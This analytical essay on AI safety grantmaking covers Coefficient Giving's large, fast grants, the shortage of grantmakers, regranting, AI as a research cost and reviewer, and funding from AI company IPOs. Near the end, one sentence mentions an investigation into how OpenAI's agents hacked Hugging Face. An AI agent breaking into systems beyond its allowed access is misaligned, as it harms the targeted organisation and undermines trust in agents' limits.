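Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, about ten times what the Long-Term Future Fund gave away in nine years.

Coefficient Giving has also sped up its decisions. Staff have shortened their investigations and removed steps that caused delay, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician and Fields Medal winner, 12 days after first speaking with him. Tsimerman is setting up an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

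Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million to Resolution, took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Of the total, $108 million is firm and $52 million depends on Resolution's hiring and computing needs. This condition gives the funder some of the protection of a two-stage grant, but it tests Resolution's ability to grow rather than the quality of its research.

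These cases show that funders can make large grants quickly. The Tsimerman award was about 50 times the average Fast Grant, and Coefficient Giving decided on it in less time than many small-grant programmes take. But Tsimerman and Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, were both well known before they asked for money. Funders already had much of the information they needed to choose them, so these decisions are weak evidence of how well a funder could choose quickly among hundreds of unknown applicants.

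A bad grant of this size also wastes more money. The Resolution grant would have paid for about 3,800 grants of the Long-Term Future Fund's average size, more than four times as many as that fund ever made. The studies of grant size give some reason to spread money more widely, though few of them covered organisations that spend heavily on computing. It's too early to judge what any of these large grants has achieved.

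### The shortage of grantmakers

Coefficient Giving names staff time as the main limit on its work, which helps explain its preference for large grants. Muehlhauser, who oversees some of its AI grantmaking, expects a new grantmaker to direct at least $30 million in their first year, and perhaps over $100 million. Someone who works 1,900 hours a year must direct nearly $16,000 an hour to reach $30 million. At that pace, they can spend less than three hours on a $42,000 grant, including time spent on rejected applications, but four months on a $10 million grant.

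The estimates of the shortage come mostly from people trying to fix it. Hazell (2026), who works at Coefficient Giving, puts the number of AI safety grantmakers in the world at 30 to 60 in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, warns in *Grantmaking for AI safety* that much of the new money could take years to spend.

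Others doubt that the field needs many more grantmakers. Abramovitch divided the estimated 1,400 workers by 50 grantmakers and got 28 each, which seemed manageable, especially since many of the workers are employed by companies or governments and don't need grants. The Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the relevant number is how many people could work on AI safety if someone funded them. That is a fair answer, but nobody has a good estimate.

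Applicants were also plentiful. Coefficient Giving reported more than 1,500 applications for its grantmaking and generalist jobs in an email that a rejected candidate posted. Muehlhauser had explained that it often hires fewer people than planned because too few candidates meet its standard and managers have little time to train them. The shortage of grantmakers therefore results partly from the standard Coefficient Giving chooses to set. If a slightly weaker candidate would direct $30 million sensibly, hiring them may do more good than leaving the money unspent.

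Much depends on what the new staff would do. Coefficient Giving closed an open call for proposals to spend more time on "active grantmaking", in which staff identify a gap, design an organisation to fill it and recruit a founder. This takes far more time per dollar than answering applications. Muehlhauser reports strong success with it, but another commenter, Aaron Scher, had not seen good enough evidence to be confident in it. It would help if Coefficient Giving published how the organisations started this way have fared, particularly if it included the failures.

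### Whether many part-time judges scale better

Regranting programs respond to the shortage differently, by letting many experts make grants alongside their other work. Manifund argues that these regrantors can offer grantees advice and introductions, and give them closer attention than full-time staff who each handle hundreds of grants. It also argues that regranting gives more influence to experts with good records and makes the field less dependent on a few funders' views.

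In reply to Muehlhauser, the writer Scott Alexander pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires people, sometimes including Alexander, to spend a month or two judging applications and directing millions of dollars. He argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same, and if it doesn't, the fund should stop. Muehlhauser replied that the fund mostly responds to applications, which is quicker than creating organisations, and that grantmakers with more time and information might have rejected some of its grants.

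If a hundred experts each spent half their time for a month judging applications, they would supply about 8,000 hours, only roughly what four full-time grantmakers work in a year. That is about 0.3 per cent of the annual working time of a field of 1,400 people. The main advantage of part-time judging is that experts may already know the applicants and the subject, and so need less time for each decision.

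The record is mixed. The Long-Term Future Fund's part-time managers fell behind, and Manifund's regrantors sometimes waited for one another to pay. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026) worries about a return to the "freewheeling regranting" of 2022, when the Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave money away quickly. Having many independent judges also raises the chance that at least one will fund a harmful project the others would have rejected.

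Some newer proposals combine the two approaches. Lightcone Commons, a platform that decided its first round of grants in 2026, lets donors defer to evaluators with good track records and share the cost of a project. *What's wrong with grantmaking* proposes separating the work of identifying gaps, designing projects and assessing applicants. Full-time staff could then concentrate on gaps and project design, and leave much of the assessment to part-time experts, who often know the applicants better.

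### AI as a research cost and a research worker

Many alignment experiments need computing power before they can produce any results, which raises the start-up cost in the earlier grant-size formula. If that cost rises from $20,000 to $100,000 while returns diminish at the same rate (b = 0.5), the best grant size rises from $40,000 to $200,000.

Funders have begun to pay for computing directly. In its 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy offered to cover computing and access to commercial models. Thinking Machines offers up to $50,000 in credits on its own service for training models, and Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* combines money with computing and office space. Credits are quick to hand out and hard to spend on anything else, but they tie the research to the supplier's tools.

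AI agents can now do some of the research. Resolution plans to spend heavily on AI systems that help its staff with alignment theory. When funders can buy research labour without a long search for staff, returns should diminish more slowly. If b rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the best grant size rises from twice the start-up cost to five times.

AI may have the opposite effect for some people. If an AI tutor cuts the time a newcomer needs to learn the field from six months to two, a start-up cost of $50,000 falls to about $17,000, and the best grant size also falls. Nobody seems to have measured either effect among alignment researchers, so funders can't assume that AI generally favours large grants.

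AI systems that can do research also make it harder to decide when to spend. Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (Forethought, 2026) discusses why spending philanthropic money on AI labour could be valuable during an intelligence explosion, a period when AI rapidly improves itself. If a dollar will buy twice as much research next year, a funder has a reason to wait. But Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. A funder could act on both arguments by paying for people now and saving some money for computing.

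More AI labour is useful only if people can check what it produces. If AI agents produce hypotheses and experiments faster than researchers can test them, the bottleneck moves from having ideas to testing them.

The problem could be especially bad in alignment, where people often disagree about what would count as success. A funder might get more from paying for replication, test environments and expert checking than from paying for more new ideas.

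Slow funding also matters more when research is faster. Suppose a project takes four months of reading and coding and two months of checking, after a nine-month wait for the grant. The wait is 60 per cent of the 15-month total. If AI cuts the reading and coding to one month, the wait is 75 per cent of a 12-month total.

### AI-written applications and AI reviewers

AI makes applications quicker to write, so applicants should waste less effort. But in Gross and Bergstrom's model, proposals help a funder only because a strong proposal is easier to write for a good idea than for a poor one. If AI can write an equally polished proposal for a poor idea, the funder learns much less from the text. Fast programmes are especially vulnerable to this problem because their application forms are short.

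Some applicants can still offer evidence that is harder to fake, such as working code, earlier results or a reference from someone the funder trusts. Regrantors and headhunters also rely less on written proposals. But funders may fall back on people they already know, which would shut out the newcomers that open programmes are meant to find.

AI could also help review applications. Reviewing was only a small part of the cost of the Australian funding round described earlier, so cheaper review would have saved little there. Help with reviewing could matter much more to a funder with plenty of money but too few staff. An AI system could summarise a project's earlier work, look for errors or flag possible misuse before a person reads the application.

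There is little public evidence on whether AI can choose good projects. One contributor to *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) calls AI systems "superhuman at forecasting". That skill would be useful in a reviewer, but alignment funders don't appear to have published a test of it on real applications. Manifund used an AI assistant to rank its grants in hindsight, which is much easier than predicting how grants will turn out.

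A funder could run a better test by asking an AI system to predict outcomes from its old applications and comparing the system's accuracy with that of the original reviewers. The system's training data would have to end before the results came out, or the system might repeat results it was trained on. Applicants would also learn to write for an AI reviewer, so the test might overstate the system's accuracy on new applications.

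### Money from AI companies and their staff

Much more money may be coming. Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that the company's charitable fund, its employees' pledged shares and its matching donations were together worth about $156 billion. After three days of trading, the same shares were worth about $144 billion.

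That estimate leaves out the seven founders' promise to give away 80 per cent of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. Anthropic's filing calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and that charities working on global health and animal welfare also hope for some of the money. But if only 1 per cent of the $144 billion went to AI safety, the field would receive more than $1.4 billion, and grantmakers have a few months to prepare for it.

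Alignment funding in 2026 depends on how well the AI industry does. According to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Chen, the co-founder of Manifund, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose 80 per cent of their value within two years. One contributor, who reported that Claude had put the chance at 10 per cent, thought it might be higher.

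A fall of that size would turn $144 billion into about $29 billion. If the chance of such a fall is 10 per cent, the expected loss is only 8 per cent, which a funder could absorb. The greater danger is that most funders would lose money at the same time, so having five of them would protect a research group less than it seems to. Chen suspects that Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's largest donor, and Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also have much of their wealth in AI.

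Another contributor suggested that a fall in the AI companies' value may not matter much, because alignment funding would be less urgent if AI stalled. That is plausible for some kinds of crash, but the companies could also lose value because of a price war, or because a government favoured a rival, while AI kept improving. Funders can protect grantees by selling some shares when the rules allow it and by paying two or three years of funding up front. When FTX collapsed in 2022, charities lost money that the Future Fund had promised but not yet paid.

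Independence is a separate worry, because some of the organisations that want this money also assess the companies it comes from. For example, Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports fears that donors from AI companies will avoid groups that want to stop or slow AI development, and that the donors' shared views will narrow the field. (Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, a news site about AI.) But donors who know the technology well may also spot good research that others miss, so refusing all their money could leave some of that research unfunded.

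METR, which evaluates AI models, refuses money from AI companies and their executives, while the research group Epoch AI accepts company money. A company can also give to a fund that someone else controls. OpenAI committed $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. The UK AI Security Institute leads that project, so OpenAI has a less direct role in choosing grantees than it had with its own Superalignment grants. A fund that hopes for more money still has a reason to please its donors, and it would be more independent if they committed several years' money at the start.
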